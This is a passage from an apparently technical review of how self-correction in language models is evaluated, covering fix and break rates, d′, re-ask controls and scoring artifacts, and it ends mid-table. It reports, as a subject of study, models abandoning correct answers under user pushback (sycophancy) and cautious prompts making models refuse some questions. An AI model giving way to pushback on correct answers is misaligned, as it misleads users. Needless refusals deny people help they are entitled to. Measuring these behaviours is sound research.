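BoolQ is a convenient example because its questions have only two possible answers, so changing a wrong answer always corrects it. With more than two possible answers, some changes replace one wrong answer with another. The fix rate is then the detection rate multiplied by r, the share of changed wrong answers that become correct. A procedure that changes every answer fixes only a share r of the errors, so a curve of fixes against breaks ends at a height of r instead of 100%.

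The baseline for random revision also depends on r, the probability that a replacement for a wrong answer is correct. If a procedure ignores the evidence and changes a random share of all answers, its break rate B equals that share and its fix rate F is r times as large, so random revision follows the line F = rB. On a four-option test, a model that picks randomly among the other three options has r = 1/3. On open-ended questions, a random replacement is almost never correct, so the line is nearly flat along the bottom of the graph.

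For this reason, d′ has to be calculated from the rates at which answers change. A model that changes half its answers at random on a four-option test has a break rate of 50% and a fix rate of 16.7%. Using the fix rate in the formula gives a d′ of −0.97, as if the model could spot errors but tended to change the correct answers instead. Using the detection rate, the share of wrong answers that it changes, gives the right value of zero, because that rate is also 50%.

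Many papers report fix and break rates but leave out miscorrections, so readers cannot calculate the detection rate. It is never lower than the fix rate, though, so d′ is at least z(F) − z(B). With programs and essays, a model can change a correct answer and leave it correct. The break rate then understates how often the procedure changes correct work, while a count of every edit would include harmless rewording. In such cases, an explicit verdict on each first answer gives a cleaner measure of discrimination.

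The threshold rule above uses a single value of r, which assumes that strong evidence of error doesn't also make a repair more likely. The experiment with Gemma 3 27B supports this assumption as an approximation. The model answered 7,227 trivia questions, judged each answer and then answered again. It judged 32% of its wrong answers to be wrong and changed 97% of these. It also changed 27% of the wrong answers it had approved. In both groups, roughly a third of the changes produced a correct answer.

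Neither the model's stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted which changes would succeed. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations did somewhat better. Given one successful and one unsuccessful change, it would rank the successful one higher 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A procedure with access to those activations could therefore use a different r for each answer, though the benefit would probably be small.

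### Tracing the curve

A single test of a procedure gives one point, and many different curves pass through it. The Llama calculation holds d′ fixed, yet moving from the actual criterion to the best one raises the ratio of fix rate to break rate from 6.4 to 13.8, raises the break-even accuracy from 86.5% to 93.2%, and turns a loss into a gain. An evaluator who saw only these results might wrongly conclude that the model had become a better checker.

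Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, found an effect of this kind in models that check maths solutions. False alarms fell in all 15 combinations of model and wording when the conversation already included a completed check and repair of a different problem. They also tested the models on wrong solutions and found that the criterion had become stricter in all 15. Thirteen of these shifts remained significant after correction for multiple tests, while no change in d′ did. They note that the test for d′ was only half as sensitive. This follows from the formulas, which give d′ twice the standard error of c when both are calculated from the same two rates. The result is therefore strong evidence that the criterion moved, but weaker evidence that discrimination stayed the same.

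Sometimes two points are enough to rank two methods. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare CoVe, in which a model writes and answers questions to check its own work, with RARR, in which it looks up evidence. On AQUA, a set of algebra word problems, RARR fixed 49.3% of errors and broke 4.3% of correct answers, while CoVe fixed 36.0% and broke 8.0%. Because RARR did better on both measures, a difference in criterion alone cannot explain the result. On the other two tasks, RARR broke fewer correct answers but also fixed slightly fewer errors. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, RARR fixed 30.7% and broke 5.5%, while CoVe fixed 31.6% and broke 8.1%. The results on these two tasks could mean either that RARR is the better method or that it is more cautious about changing answers.

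To tell these apart, an evaluator needs several points from each method. One way to get them is to vary the strength of the instruction while keeping the first answers the same. Zhang did this with five instructions, ranging from keeping the answer unless the passage directly contradicted it to switching at any plausible weakness. If the instructions move only the criterion, d′ should stay about the same. If d′ changes, the instructions are also affecting how well the model spots errors, and the points don't belong to a single curve. Each instruction needs its own run, and five instructions may give points that lie close together.

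Confidence scores give a whole curve from one run. The evaluator records a confidence score for each first answer, has the model produce a revised answer to every question, and accepts the revision only where that score is below a cut-off. Moving the cut-off from the lowest score to the highest traces the curve. Accepting a revised answer that matches the first one changes nothing, so the curve may end before the break rate reaches 100%. Landy describes the equivalent method for people, in which a five-step rating scale gives four points on the curve.

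The score has to vary with correctness, which is a different requirement from being accurate on average. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help choose which answers to revise.

Without running new experiments, evaluators can also compare a new, more cautious method with an existing one applied to only some of the questions. Applying the existing method to a random half of the questions would halve both its fix rate and its break rate. Other fractions would scale both rates in the same way, so the resulting points lie on a straight line from the method's original point to the corner where no answers change. The new method should at least lie above that line. This doesn't prove that it discriminates better, since a stricter version of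 the old method would normally lie above the line too, but a method on or below the line is no better than using the old one less often.

### How well the theory fits language models

The standard theory assumes that evidence comes in degrees, that both groups have equal spread, and that the criterion can move while discrimination stays fixed. Researchers have tested each assumption on language models, though mostly on tasks other than answer revision.

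Dong and colleagues found that models do not always respond to evidence gradually. They asked models whether a tool would help in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. A fixed rule scored each action from −3 to +3 by how much it would help. In 19 of the 21 models with a well-measured criterion, the share of "yes" answers jumped between −1 and 0. The share hardly changed on either side of the jump, and no model reliably said yes more often at +3 than at +1. A step function predicted the answers to new questions as well as a smooth curve did.

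The predicted gain of 0.5 points for Llama depends on graded evidence. Landy describes an alternative theory in which an observer either detects the signal or doesn't, so the trade-off curve consists of straight lines. Under that theory, if Llama had changed exactly the answers that it detected as wrong, a stricter criterion would have removed fixes and breaks in equal proportion, and the best it could have done was to change nothing. Cacioli's work offers some support for graded evidence. He measured confidence by the probability a model assigned to the words of its answer, and sorted the answers by this measure into four equal groups. Accuracy rose from each group to the next for all four models he tested, on both sets of factual questions. The step that Dong and colleagues observed may mean only that models can't judge how large an effect a tool would have.

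Cacioli also tested whether the two groups have equal spread. Plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) turns the standard trade-off curve into a straight line whose slope is the ratio of the two standard deviations, so equal spread gives a slope of 1. On TriviaQA, the slopes were 0.78 for Mistral-7B, 0.91 for the instruction-trained Llama-3-8B, 1.01 for Gemma-2-9B and 1.18 for the base Llama-3-8B. The lines were very straight, so bell curves describe the groups reasonably well, but the spreads clearly differ for some models.

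When the spreads differ, d′ varies along the curve, so a stricter procedure can have a different d′ without checking any better or worse. Forecasts also become less certain. If the curve through the Llama row were as uneven as the most extreme of Cacioli's, a stricter criterion would gain anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8 points. When an evaluator has a full curve, reporting the area under it is safer because the area doesn't depend on the shape of the distributions.

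The evidence on whether the criterion can be moved by itself is mixed. An earlier analysis of 168,000 trials, using three of the same four models, tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, shifts only the criterion. Higher temperatures did move the criterion, but they also increased the area under the curve, even as accuracy fell. This is probably because temperature changes the answers themselves, whereas an experimenter who changes a person's criterion leaves the question and the evidence the same. In the same analysis, prompts that encouraged caution reduced discrimination and led two of the models to refuse 8% and 11% of the questions.

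Cacioli later found that automatic scoring had missed many correct answers in this data, including 53% of those from one model and 26% from another. Longer answers were the main cause, because the program often failed to recognise a correct answer inside a full sentence. With corrected scores and a different measure, the information carried by confidence barely changed as temperature rose for three of the four models. It is therefore unclear whether temperature affects discrimination, but varying temperature is still a poor way to trace a curve because it changes the answers.

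Dong and colleagues had more success by intervening directly. They shifted a model's internal activations in a direction associated with taking action, then trained an ordinary copy of the model to imitate the shifted one. In four models from three developers, this moved the criterion without significantly changing discrimination. When they trained on the correct answers instead, discrimination improved and the criterion also moved.

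Evaluators can run a similar test without access to a model's internals. For example, in a task that asked models to judge whether texts were AI-written, *Represented but misread* (2026) varied the order of the two answer options and told models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from AI. Neither change should affect d′ if the theory holds. Individual answers often depended on the order of the options, so a criterion measured with only one order may partly reflect a preference for the first or last option. Dong and colleagues found a related problem with the words "yes" and "no". When they reversed the question so that "no" meant acting, four of 16 models turned out to be cautious mainly because they preferred to answer "no". A checking prompt can have the same flaw, and asking both "Is this answer correct?" and "Is this answer wrong?" would reveal it.

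### Confidence as a second decision

Psychologists call a judgment about whether an earlier decision was right a type 2 judgment. In a type 2 analysis, a hit is usually high confidence in a correct answer, and a false alarm is high confidence in a wrong one. For answer revision, these labels have to be reversed, because the signal to detect is a wrong answer and low confidence is the reason to change it. The reversal leaves d′ and the area under the curve the same but changes the sign of c.

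A widely used type 2 measure, meta-d′, estimates how good the first decision would have to be to explain the observed pattern of confidence. Dividing it by the d′ of the first decision is meant to show how efficiently a person judges their own performance. But the measure requires a first decision between two alternatives, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) also points out, and an open-ended question has no such decision. Cacioli withdrew the ratio after using it in an earlier version of his paper, because both of its parts came from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forced the result close to 1.

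He replaced it with the share of the uncertainty about an answer's correctness that the model's confidence removes. This was 30% for the base version of Llama-3-8B, the least accurate of the four models on TriviaQA, and 15% for Gemma-2-9B, the most accurate. Before the scoring correction, the ranking by this measure was the exact reverse of the ranking by accuracy. Afterwards the pattern was weaker on TriviaQA and disappeared on the second set of questions. Four small models are too few to show how accuracy and self-knowledge are related in general, but they do show that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its confidence would pick out the answers worth revising.

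## Controls that keep the two rates from misleading

The fix rate and the break rate count changed answers regardless of what caused the change, which also affects any d′ calculated from them. Some answers would have changed without the criticism or challenge. Others change because the model had more room to write, the prompt suggested a different answer, or the scoring program misread a reply. Without controls, an evaluator may attribute all of these changes to the revision procedure.

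### Answers that change on any second request

A model may answer the same question differently the second time because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. Evaluators can remove this randomness with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, but some answers still change. *Phantom Gains* (2026) reports that between two greedy runs of an unchanged model on 200 maths problems, nine answers went from correct to wrong and six from wrong to correct. Much of this variation arises because servers process many requests together, which slightly alters the arithmetic. With 64 requests at a time, 16 of the 200 answers switched between correct and wrong, compared with four when requests were processed one at a time. Even four changes matter when evaluating an accurate model, because a break rate of about 0.5% can be enough to lower its accuracy.

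Changes of this kind can look like skilful checking. Suppose a model always gets the same 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and guesses on the other 40. On average, 80 of its first answers are correct. If it then answers every question afresh, on average it fixes 10 of its 20 errors and breaks 10 of its 80 correct answers, so F is 50% and B is 12.5%. That gives a d′ of 1.15, close to the 1.22 for Llama on BoolQ, even though the model checked nothing. All its errors are on questions where it guessed, so answering afresh changes a larger share of its errors than of its correct answers.

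The same thing happens with any mix of questions. If a model has a chance q of answering a question correctly, and its two answers are independent, then a correct answer followed by a wrong one and a wrong answer followed by a correct one each have probability q(1 − q). On average, there are as many fixes as breaks, so accuracy doesn't change and F/B equals p/(1 − p). At 80% accuracy, answering again from scratch produces a fix rate four times the break rate.

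A re-ask control measures these changes. The evaluator sends a second request that matches the real one but leaves out the criticism, challenge or peer answer, then counts fixes and breaks again. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, do this by replaying the same conversation with only the line of pushback deleted. If F₀ and B₀ are the control's rates, the criticism changes accuracy, compared with merely asking again, by

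(1 − p)(F − F₀) − p(B − B₀)

The evaluator has to subtract the two control rates separately. In the example above, half of the wrong answers change but only an eighth of the correct ones do, so the overall rate of 20% is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

The wording of the control also affects how often a model changes its answer. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, compared three ways of asking GPT-4o the same 198 science questions again. When it answered from scratch each time, 22.4% of the pairs of answers disagreed. When it was shown its earlier answer and asked to answer again, it changed 8.8% of its answers. Asking it to "reconsider" raised that to 16.7%. Showing the model its earlier answer seems to make it more likely to repeat that answer, while "reconsider" hints that something may be wrong. The control should therefore keep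 that hint when measuring what a critique adds, but use the neutral wording when measuring the whole procedure. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) uses a baseline that hides the model's first answer and offers no advice, so any changes come only from random sampling and small differences in the prompt.

A control can also change more answers than the procedure does. Hao and colleagues found that, on one benchmark, Qwen3-Plus changed 74% of its answers when asked to reconsider alone, but 48% when it also saw answers from other copies of itself. The difference is then the net effect of the added material and doesn't identify which individual answers that material changed.

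### Atypical first answers

Evaluators often test revision on selected answers, such as known errors or answers to questions on which several copies of a model disagree. This selection favours answers that the model would not usually give. Suppose a model gets a question right nine times in ten, and the evaluator keeps the one wrong answer as a test case. A fresh answer would be correct 90% of the time, so F would be 90% even if the model never checked the original. Similarly, if the evaluator keeps a lucky correct answer to a question that the model usually gets wrong, the model's return to its usual answer counts as a break.

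The main experiment by Hao and colleagues used only questions that had produced disagreement, and this kind of selection is one reason why 37% of answers changed without any peer information. Huang and Zhang isolated the effect on moral questions by replaying conversations containing an answer that the model had given in only a minority of its earlier attempts. When the user then gave a contrary opinion, the rate of returning to the usual answer rose by 32.5 to 76.8 points in nine of ten models, almost regardless of how the user worded the opinion.

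Subtracting a re-ask control may not remove this effect completely, because models tend to keep the answer already in the conversation, even an unusual one, until a new message disrupts that tendency. To see the effect more clearly, an evaluator can sample several first answers to each question and report F and B separately for the usual and unusual ones.

### Room to reply

A limit on reply length can determine whether pushback seems to help or harm, as it did for Qwen3-4B. Lee tested Qwen3-4B and three other open models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and ARC-Challenge, which covers school science. Each model first answered with a single letter, without reasoning. Lee then sent every model the same uninformative challenge, let it reply freely up to the length limit, and made it choose a final letter.

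| Model and questions | Limit in tokens | Initial accuracy | Fix rate | Break rate | Change in accuracy, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MMLU | 96 | 54.0% | 3.3% | 3.9% | −0.6 (−1.5 to +0.2) |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 (−3.3 to +0.6) |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 (+2.9 to +8.5) |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 21.8% | 13.0% | −2.6 (−5.1 to −0.3) |
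| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 43.1% | 12.6% | +3.8 (+0.9 to +6.8) |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 59.0% | 27.3% | 16.9% | +1.2 (−2.8 to +5.2) |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 59.0% | 33.7% | 19.7% | +2.2 (−2.2 to +6.6) |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 85.9% | 21.3% | 3.6% | −0.1 (−1.7 to +1.3) |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 85.9% | 49.6% | 3.6% | +3.9 (+2.1 to +5.9) |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6% | 36.8% | 12.8% | −1.2 (−4.8 to +2.4) |

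In the four direct comparisons, longer replies raised the fix rate by 6 to 31 points, while the break rate changed by −0.4 to +5.2 points. The ARC results for Qwen3-4B are especially clear because the break rate was 3.6% with both limits. A looser criterion would have raised both rates, so the longer replies must have helped the model spot its errors or find the right replacements. Lee doesn't report how many wrong answers changed to other wrong answers, so we can't tell better detection from better repair.

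Short limits cut many replies off mid-reasoning, and the model then has to choose a letter anyway. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-4B's median reply was 396 tokens long. In a separate run with a limit of 256, 83% of its replies were cut off. The complete replies fixed 46.7% of wrong answers, and the truncated ones fixed 19.3%. Even at 1,024 tokens, the 6% of replies that were cut off broke 38.7% of correct answers, compared with 12.4% for complete replies. Harder questions probably draw longer replies, so truncation may explain only part of these gaps. The comparisons in the table avoid that problem because each pair of runs used the same questions.

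However, Lee did not run a re-ask control. The models gave their first answers without reasoning, so a long reply to the challenge was their first chance to work through the question. A neutral request to answer again, with the same 1,024-token limit, might have produced much of the gain. The experiment is good evidence that short token limits hide fixes, but it doesn't show how much the challenge itself contributed.

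### Wording and answer format

SycEval, a benchmark for sycophancy, compares user objections made before the model answers with those made afterwards. On maths questions, its developers found more sycophancy when the objection came first (61.75% compared with 56.52%) and attributed the difference to timing. But Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that at the two weaker of SycEval's four levels of objection, the early prompt named an alternative answer, while the late one only told the model that it was wrong.

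They wrote the missing version, a late objection that names an answer, and tested it on three small open models. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's answer by 14.1 to 49.5 points, depending on the model, the task and the strength of the objection. When both versions named an answer, the models agreed with the early objection less often than with the late one in three of five tests. For Llama-3.1-8B's free-form answers, agreement was 12.4 points higher with the early objection in SycEval's original comparison, but 14.4 points higher with the late one when both versions named an answer.

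On multiple-choice questions, the late objection had these effects with and without a named answer:

| Model | Fix rate, no answer named | Fix rate, answer named | Break rate, no answer named | Break rate, answer named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 77.8% | 18.5% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8% | 42.4% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 96.0% | 29.3% | 59.2% |

The fix rates are large because, when the model's first answer was wrong, the user named the correct one and the model only had to accept it. F therefore measures how readily a model accepts a correct suggestion, which is easier than finding the error and working out the answer alone. A benchmark that mixes objections with and without a named answer would combine two tasks in one rate.

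The position of a formatting instruction can also affect the break rate. Benchmarks often tell models to answer in a fixed form so that a program can grade them. Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction from the pushback to the original question and changed the wording slightly. On the same 36 questions, the break rate rose by 19.0 points for Qwen2.5-3B and fell by 7.8 points for Qwen3-4B. The difference between the models is significant after correction for the paper's main comparisons, but not after correction for all 41.

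A second experiment avoided the wording problem by keeping the sentence identical and changing its position. In free-form answers, Llama-3.1-8B's break rate fell from 54.7% to 42.8%, while its fix rate barely changed. The combined measure fell by only 5.1 points, so reporting it alone would have hidden most of the improvement. Moving the sentence had no detectable effect on Qwen3-4B's combined measure.

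Format instructions can also leave a model no room to reason. When the pushback told it to reply with a single letter, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 80.1% of its correct answers, compared with 59.5% without any format instruction. OLMo-2 7B did the opposite and never changed an answer in Lee's test without a free reply. A very short format can therefore overstate how readily one model changes its answers and understate it for another.

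### Whose answer the model revises

Chat models receive each part of a conversation with a label for its source, such as the user, the model itself or a software tool. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Ken Tsui placed the same wrong answer under two of these labels. In one condition, the error stood in the model's own reply, and the model continued writing from there. In the other, it stood in the user's message, and the model wrote a new reply. Tsui then calculated a "blind spot":

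blind spot = 1 − (share of own errors corrected / share of user errors corrected)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning. At that level, a model that corrects 80% of the user's errors corrects only about 28% of the same errors when they appear as its own. Adding "Wait" after the model's error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the error but did not start to do so without the added word. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

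These figures come from planted errors. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected errors as coming from the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Besides the label, the two conditions differ in format, since the model continues an unfinished reply in one and starts a new reply in the other. Most self-correction prompts start a new reply, so their fix rates may be reduced less than the 64.5% suggests.

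In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) used the same request for a new reply in every condition. They planted a wrong step in a model's reasoning and selected the tasks where the model failed to correct it unprompted. They then told the model to check its reasoning, either directly or after repeating the wrong step as a user message, a tool's output or a note from memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task set, with 30 tasks each, attributing the step to at least one of these outside sources significantly raised the share of replies that explicitly rejected it. The largest gain in each of those 10 combinations was between 23 and 93 percentage points.

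Repeating a step also draws attention to it, so they tested a copy still labelled as the model's own reasoning. For Qwen2.5-72B on maths problems, this raised explicit rejections by only 6.7 points, while labelling the copy as memory added another 46.7. The label clearly affects what the model says about a step, but it had no significant effect on the final answers, because the models often recalculated the correct result without mentioning the mistake. Counting only explicit rejections would have suggested a large improvement when F hardly changed, though 30 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate change.

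Neither study measured false alarms by presenting correct steps under an outside label. A model might detect other people's errors better, or it might object more readily to anything someone else wrote. In a reverse test, Chen and colleagues inserted wrong claims into tasks that a model had solved. Qwen2.5-72B adopted the claim about 83% of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time under an outside label. But the inserted claims were all wrong, so a model could do well by rejecting every outside claim, and the test doesn't show whether Qwen2.5-72B would also reject correct ones.

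Handing an answer to a second model changes both the reviewer and the answer's stated author, so any comparison between self-correction and critique mixes the two effects. To separate them, the evaluator can show each model its own answers as if someone else had written them, presenting correct and wrong answers in the same form.

### Scoring the final answers

Some replies are cut off by the length limit or never state a clear answer, and the rule for scoring them can change the rates more than the revision procedure does. Suppose a model starts with 100 correct answers, and after revision 75 are still correct, 10 are wrong and 15 are unreadable. The break rate is 10% if unreadable replies count as unchanged, 11.8% if they are excluded, and 25% if they count as wrong. Huang and Zhang exclude them, then check whether their main results for fixed-format answers would keep the same sign if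 all the unreadable replies were counted in the same direction.

Counting missing answers as "kept" can create a false difference between two prompts. Gupta and colleagues scored truncated free-form replies as not giving way. For Qwen3-4B, 21% of replies were truncated when the format instruction was in the pushback, compared with 38% when it was in the question. That gap could have produced a false effect, so they compared truncation with changes in behaviour question by question. Adjusting for truncation changed the difference between the two models only from 6.1 to 6.3 points.

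The damage depends on whether readability differs between the first and final answers, as it did in some tests in *The Calibration Floor*. If extraction errors are rare and similar on both sides, they nearly cancel. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science problems, self-correction worsened 342 answers and improved 233 across five models. Extraction errors account for only about 11 of the worsened answers and 8 of the improved ones. Another 8.7% of the worsened answers involved rounding or precision, so the scoring rule's tolerance also affects B.

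Programs that search a reply for an answer can also pick the wrong one. In Lee's early tests, they often picked up options that the model had only mentioned while reasoning. Lee therefore read the final choice from the probabilities the model gave to the four letters, which requires multiple-choice questions and access to those probabilities. An apology or other concession is not a reliable sign that the model changed its answer either. OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its full replies on MMLU with a concession but abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers.

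A person or another model usually has to judge free-form answers. Gupta and colleagues had four people label 48 replies without seeing their judge model's verdicts. On the complete replies, the judge agreed with the majority 82.9% of the time, while two people agreed 77.6% of the time on average. When the judge disagreed with the majority, it nearly always marked a correct reply as wrong. On final answers, such errors raise B and lower F. They may cancel when an evaluator compares two prompts, but they still distort the rates for each prompt.

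### A short checklist

Before trusting a pair of fix and break rates, an evaluator should:

- run a re-ask control from the same first answers and report its F and B too;
- sample several first answers per question, and separate the model's usual answers from its unusual ones;
- allow the same room for reasoning in the first answer, the revision and the control, and report how many replies ran out of space;
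- check whether one prompt names an answer that another leaves out;
- keep format instructions identical in wording and position;
- keep the label on the answer the same across conditions, and test correct answers under it as well as wrong ones;
- count unreadable replies separately, then recalculate both rates with those replies scored each way;
- compare any judge model with human graders on a sample from every condition.

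## Self-correction without outside feedback

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, a method in which one model writes an answer, then repeatedly comments on it and rewrites it. The method raised hopes that models could improve their own work without help. The team reported that the score rose from 44.0 to 67.0 on CommonGen-Hard, a test of writing text that includes a long list of given words.

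Huang and colleagues traced this gain to Self-Refine's feedback prompt, which gave fuller instructions about the task than its first prompt did. When they reran the original prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 with a single call, and self-correction then used seven calls and lowered the score to 75.1.

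They also tested reasoning questions from GSM8K, the set of grade-school maths problems used in earlier sections, and CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. They gave no answer key or other outside feedback.

| Model and questions | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
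| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Apart from GPT-3.5, each model answered only 200 questions per set, so some of the smaller losses could be chance. GPT-3.5's drop on 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions was too large to be chance, since it must have broken about half of its correct answers or more. When revision stopped as soon as an answer matched the answer key, the same model's accuracy rose to 89.7%. Random guessing with the same key would reach 87.9%, because two picks from the four options not yet tried would fix half of the errors.

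Huang and colleagues tried three feedback prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2. All three lowered accuracy, but by widely varying amounts. After one round, Llama 2 scored 43.5% on GSM8K when they asked it to report serious problems, but 58.0% when they asked it to verify its answer and explain.

*Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) argued that leading prompts and random sampling had caused the damage. One of its examples asks where you can find a snake in tall grass. GPT-3.5 first chose the correct answer, "field". When told to find problems with its answer, it noted that snakes also live in forests and switched to "tropical forest". It kept "field" when asked neutrally to verify its answer.

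They reran CommonSenseQA on the same version of GPT-3.5, with neutral prompts and the temperature at zero. Accuracy no longer collapsed, but it barely improved. When the model reasoned before its first answer, self-correction raised accuracy from 75.9% to between 76.0% and 76.5%, a gain of one to seven questions. When the model gave its first answer without reasoning, a second pass that gave reasons before a verdict raised accuracy from 75.3% to 75.9%. This is the same score the model got when it reasoned from the start, so self-correction in this case only supplied the reasoning that the first prompt had left out.

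### Keeping correct answers and repairing wrong ones

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) split self-correction into two abilities in *Confidence v.s. Critique*. Their confidence level is the probability that a correct answer stays correct after revision, which equals 1 − B. Their critique score is the probability that revision makes a wrong answer correct, which is F. They estimate both from repeated samples, so a question that the model gets right seven times in ten has a weight of 0.7 in the first measure and 0.3 in the second.

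They also propose a single score for comparing models with different initial accuracies. If p is the accuracy before revision and p′ the accuracy after it,

relative self-correction score = (p′ − p²) / (2p − 2p²) = ½ + (p′ − p) / (2p(1 − p))

The second form shows that the score is only a rescaled change in accuracy, so equal numbers of fixes and breaks cancel out, just as they do in accuracy.

One study tested 11 models on GSM8K, MMLU's academic questions and BoolQ's yes-or-no questions. Accuracy rose in 24 of the 33 combinations of model and dataset, fell in seven and stayed level in two. GPT-4 Turbo lost accuracy on all three datasets. On MMLU it fixed 49.6% of its errors, the highest rate of the 11 models, and broke 11.6% of its correct answers. Because 84.3% of its answers had been correct to start with, it broke more answers than it fixed. The prompt only asked the question again, so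 these results measure the effect of repeating a question, not the added effect of an instruction to find errors.

To see whether wording could raise one ability without lowering the other, they gave Llama 3 8B two more prompts. One stressed confidence in correct answers, and the other urged the model to look for errors. On BoolQ, where changing a wrong answer fixes it, their rates are enough to calculate d′ and the criterion:

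| Prompt | Fix rate | Break rate | d′ | c | Accuracy, from 62.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 8.9% | 3.9% | 0.42 | 1.55 | 63.2% |
| Ask again | 29.8% | 14.0% | 0.55 | 0.81 | 64.8% |
| Critique | 62.3% | 45.4% | 0.43 | −0.10 | 57.5% |

The prompts shifted the criterion a lot but left discrimination about the same. Shifting the criterion could not have helped much, because plain re-asking was already close to the best value, which is 0.91 for a d′ of 0.55 at this accuracy. On GSM8K, the critique prompt raised the fix rate by only 3 points, to 47.9%, while raising the break rate by 14 points, to 22.3%.

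Worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect. Yang and colleagues showed the model four examples and varied how many kept a correct answer and how many repaired a wrong one. More examples that kept a correct answer raised the confidence level but lowered the critique score, and only training improved both.

### Twenty-nine open models

Zhang tested self-correction much more broadly, with 29 open models and three tasks: BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations. When models always accepted the revision, accuracy fell for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ, 10 of the 28 on GSM8K and 9 of the 26 on Corr2Cause. Most changes were small. The median change was a loss of 0.6 points on BoolQ and a gain of 0.1 points on each of the other tasks.

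The extremes were much larger, and Zhang's counts of fixed and broken answers help explain some of them:

| Model and task | Fixed | Broken | Fix rate | Break rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 381 of 1,089 | 44 of 230 | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 130 of 270 | 44 of 1,049 | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 27 of 99 | 31 of 1,220 | 27.3% | 2.5% | −0.3 |
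| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 301 of 750 | 50 of 1,496 | 40.1% | 3.3% | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 213 of 805 | 49 of 1,441 | 26.5% | 3.4% | +7.3 |

Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4% accuracy and gained 25.5 points from revision. It broke nearly a fifth of its correct answers, but it had few to break. At the same rates of fixing and breaking answers, a model that started at 71% would lose 3.4 points.

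That low start also makes the gain hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-72B scored 40.9% on its first GSM8K answers in Zhang's test and 95.7% in Yang and colleagues' test, so many of Zhang's first answers probably fell well short of what the models could do. At least one of the GSM8K runs capped replies at 256 tokens, which leaves little room for a worked solution. A second pass then gives the model another chance to finish its reasoning, so the gain may not come from checking.

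The largest gain on Corr2Cause, Qwen3-Coder-30B's rise from 56.1% to 83.7%, raises a similar doubt. Three other models scored exactly 84.77% on their first answers, probably because they gave the same answer to every question. The revision prompt told models to correct any answer that the premises did not justify, so some of the gain may come from answering "no" more often overall.

Some of the results reflect how Zhang's program handled the replies. OLMo-3-7B scored 40.41% on GSM8K before and after revision, with no fixes and no breaks. The program kept the first answer unless the model explicitly changed it, and 432 answers were kept this way. Devstral, a coding model, fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ. Zhang counted unreadable answers as wrong, so it is unclear from the published accuracies how much of that drop came from bad judgment and how much from bad formatting.

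In a separate experiment, 11 models revised the same first answers to BoolQ under each of the five instructions described earlier, two of which urged the model to keep its answer and two to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. Stronger instructions to switch added more broken answers than fixed ones, as expected when most first answers are correct. The two instructions to keep the answer also did worse than the neutral one, which is more surprising. If they had only made the criterion stricter, the loss should have shrunk toward zero as the models changed fewer answers. They may also have affected discrimination, or the difference may be noise, since Zhang gives no intervals for these averages.

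### What a model can tell about its own errors

These experiments show the outcome of revision but not whether the model recognized its mistakes. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, from Google DeepMind, measured error recognition separately. When Gemma 3 27B judged its own trivia answers, it endorsed 98% of the correct ones and 68% of the wrong ones.

Because the paper treats a correct answer as the signal, its labels have to be swapped:

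| Gemma's verdict | First answer wrong | First answer correct |
|---|---|---|
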